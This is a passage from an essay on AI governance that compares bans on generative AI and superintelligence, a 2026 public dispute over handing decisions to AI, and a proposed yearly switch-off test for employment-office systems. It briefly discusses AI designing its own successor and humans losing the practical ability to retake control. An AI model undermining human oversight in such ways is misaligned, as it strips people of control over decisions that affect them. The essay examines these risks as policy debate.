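In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind that letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. DDG, a French law firm, notes that the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met. The preamble lists the loss of freedom and dignity alongside extinction, so people with Besnier's concerns could sign the statement without changing their other views.

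Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Alexandre, who would agree with Casar on little else, asks for nearly the same thing.

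The table compares what these demands would do in three cases.

| Demand | A pupil's chatbot | A program that answers the unemployed | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadin's ban on generative AI | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it generates language or images |
| Charters for each profession | Teachers set limits | Staff set limits | Little effect |
| Evaluations | Allowed if the model passes | Allowed if the model passes | The government could block it |
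| The October 2025 statement | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden until both conditions are met |
| The Sanders and Casar bill | Allowed unless the model has precursor traits | Allowed unless the model has precursor traits | Forbidden |

The two sides' demands overlap more than their motives do. Companies sell much the same general-purpose models to schools, employers and programmers, so an effective worldwide ban on generative AI would also halt most of the work that alarms safety researchers. But under a perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence, the unemployed people Larizza writes about would still get the same automatic emails.

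The two sides differ most clearly over evaluations. A chatbot that never lied, never helped a criminal and wrote an excellent essay for every pupil in France would pass every safety test, but Sadin would consider it a disaster. Safety researchers would probably worry most about a system that the public never used and that designed its own successor inside a company's laboratory. The witnesses at the theatre would have had nothing to report about such a system, because it would have taken no translator's job and spoiled no child's education.

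### The quarrel of November 2026

Late in 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, a question on which both sides have a view. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will hand over such decisions and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to *Newsweek*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by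 its report.

Amodei's distinction works for the car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can get out, but it works less well for the employment service. A program that answers emails completes a task, but it also determines which jobs an unemployed person hears about, which is a small governing decision. Sadin objects to systems that recommend what to do because a society can give up its power of decision through thousands of such tasks without ever voting on it. Kulveit and his colleagues express the same fear in their work on gradual disempowerment.

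Before people hand power to an AI, a safety researcher would ask whether it really has the aims they think it has, and whether they could take the power back. Even if both answers were yes, Besnier would oppose a handover that Carlsmith would allow. People who let a wise and kind machine settle their disputes would have given up the political art that Hermes brought them, even if every decision was better than their own. Someone who cares only about survival and someone who cares about dignity would have to disagree about this handover, however well they had worked together to ban an uncontrollable system.

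Support for human control comes from AI enthusiasts as well as critics. Alexandre expects AI to govern better than politicians but opposes letting it govern. Altman and Wang defend human control while their companies compete to build superintelligence, and defending it doesn't require them to slow down. Alexandre's requirement that AI obtain our permission is also weaker than it looks, because an official who approves several hundred recommendations a day gives permission without deciding much.

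Rey's conclusion suggests a better test. Once a year, an employment office could switch its system off for a week and see whether the staff can still do the work. If they can't, the office has lost the practical ability to refuse the system's decisions, even if the law still requires a human signature. The week would be slow and expensive, so an office judged on its speed would have a strong reason to skip it.
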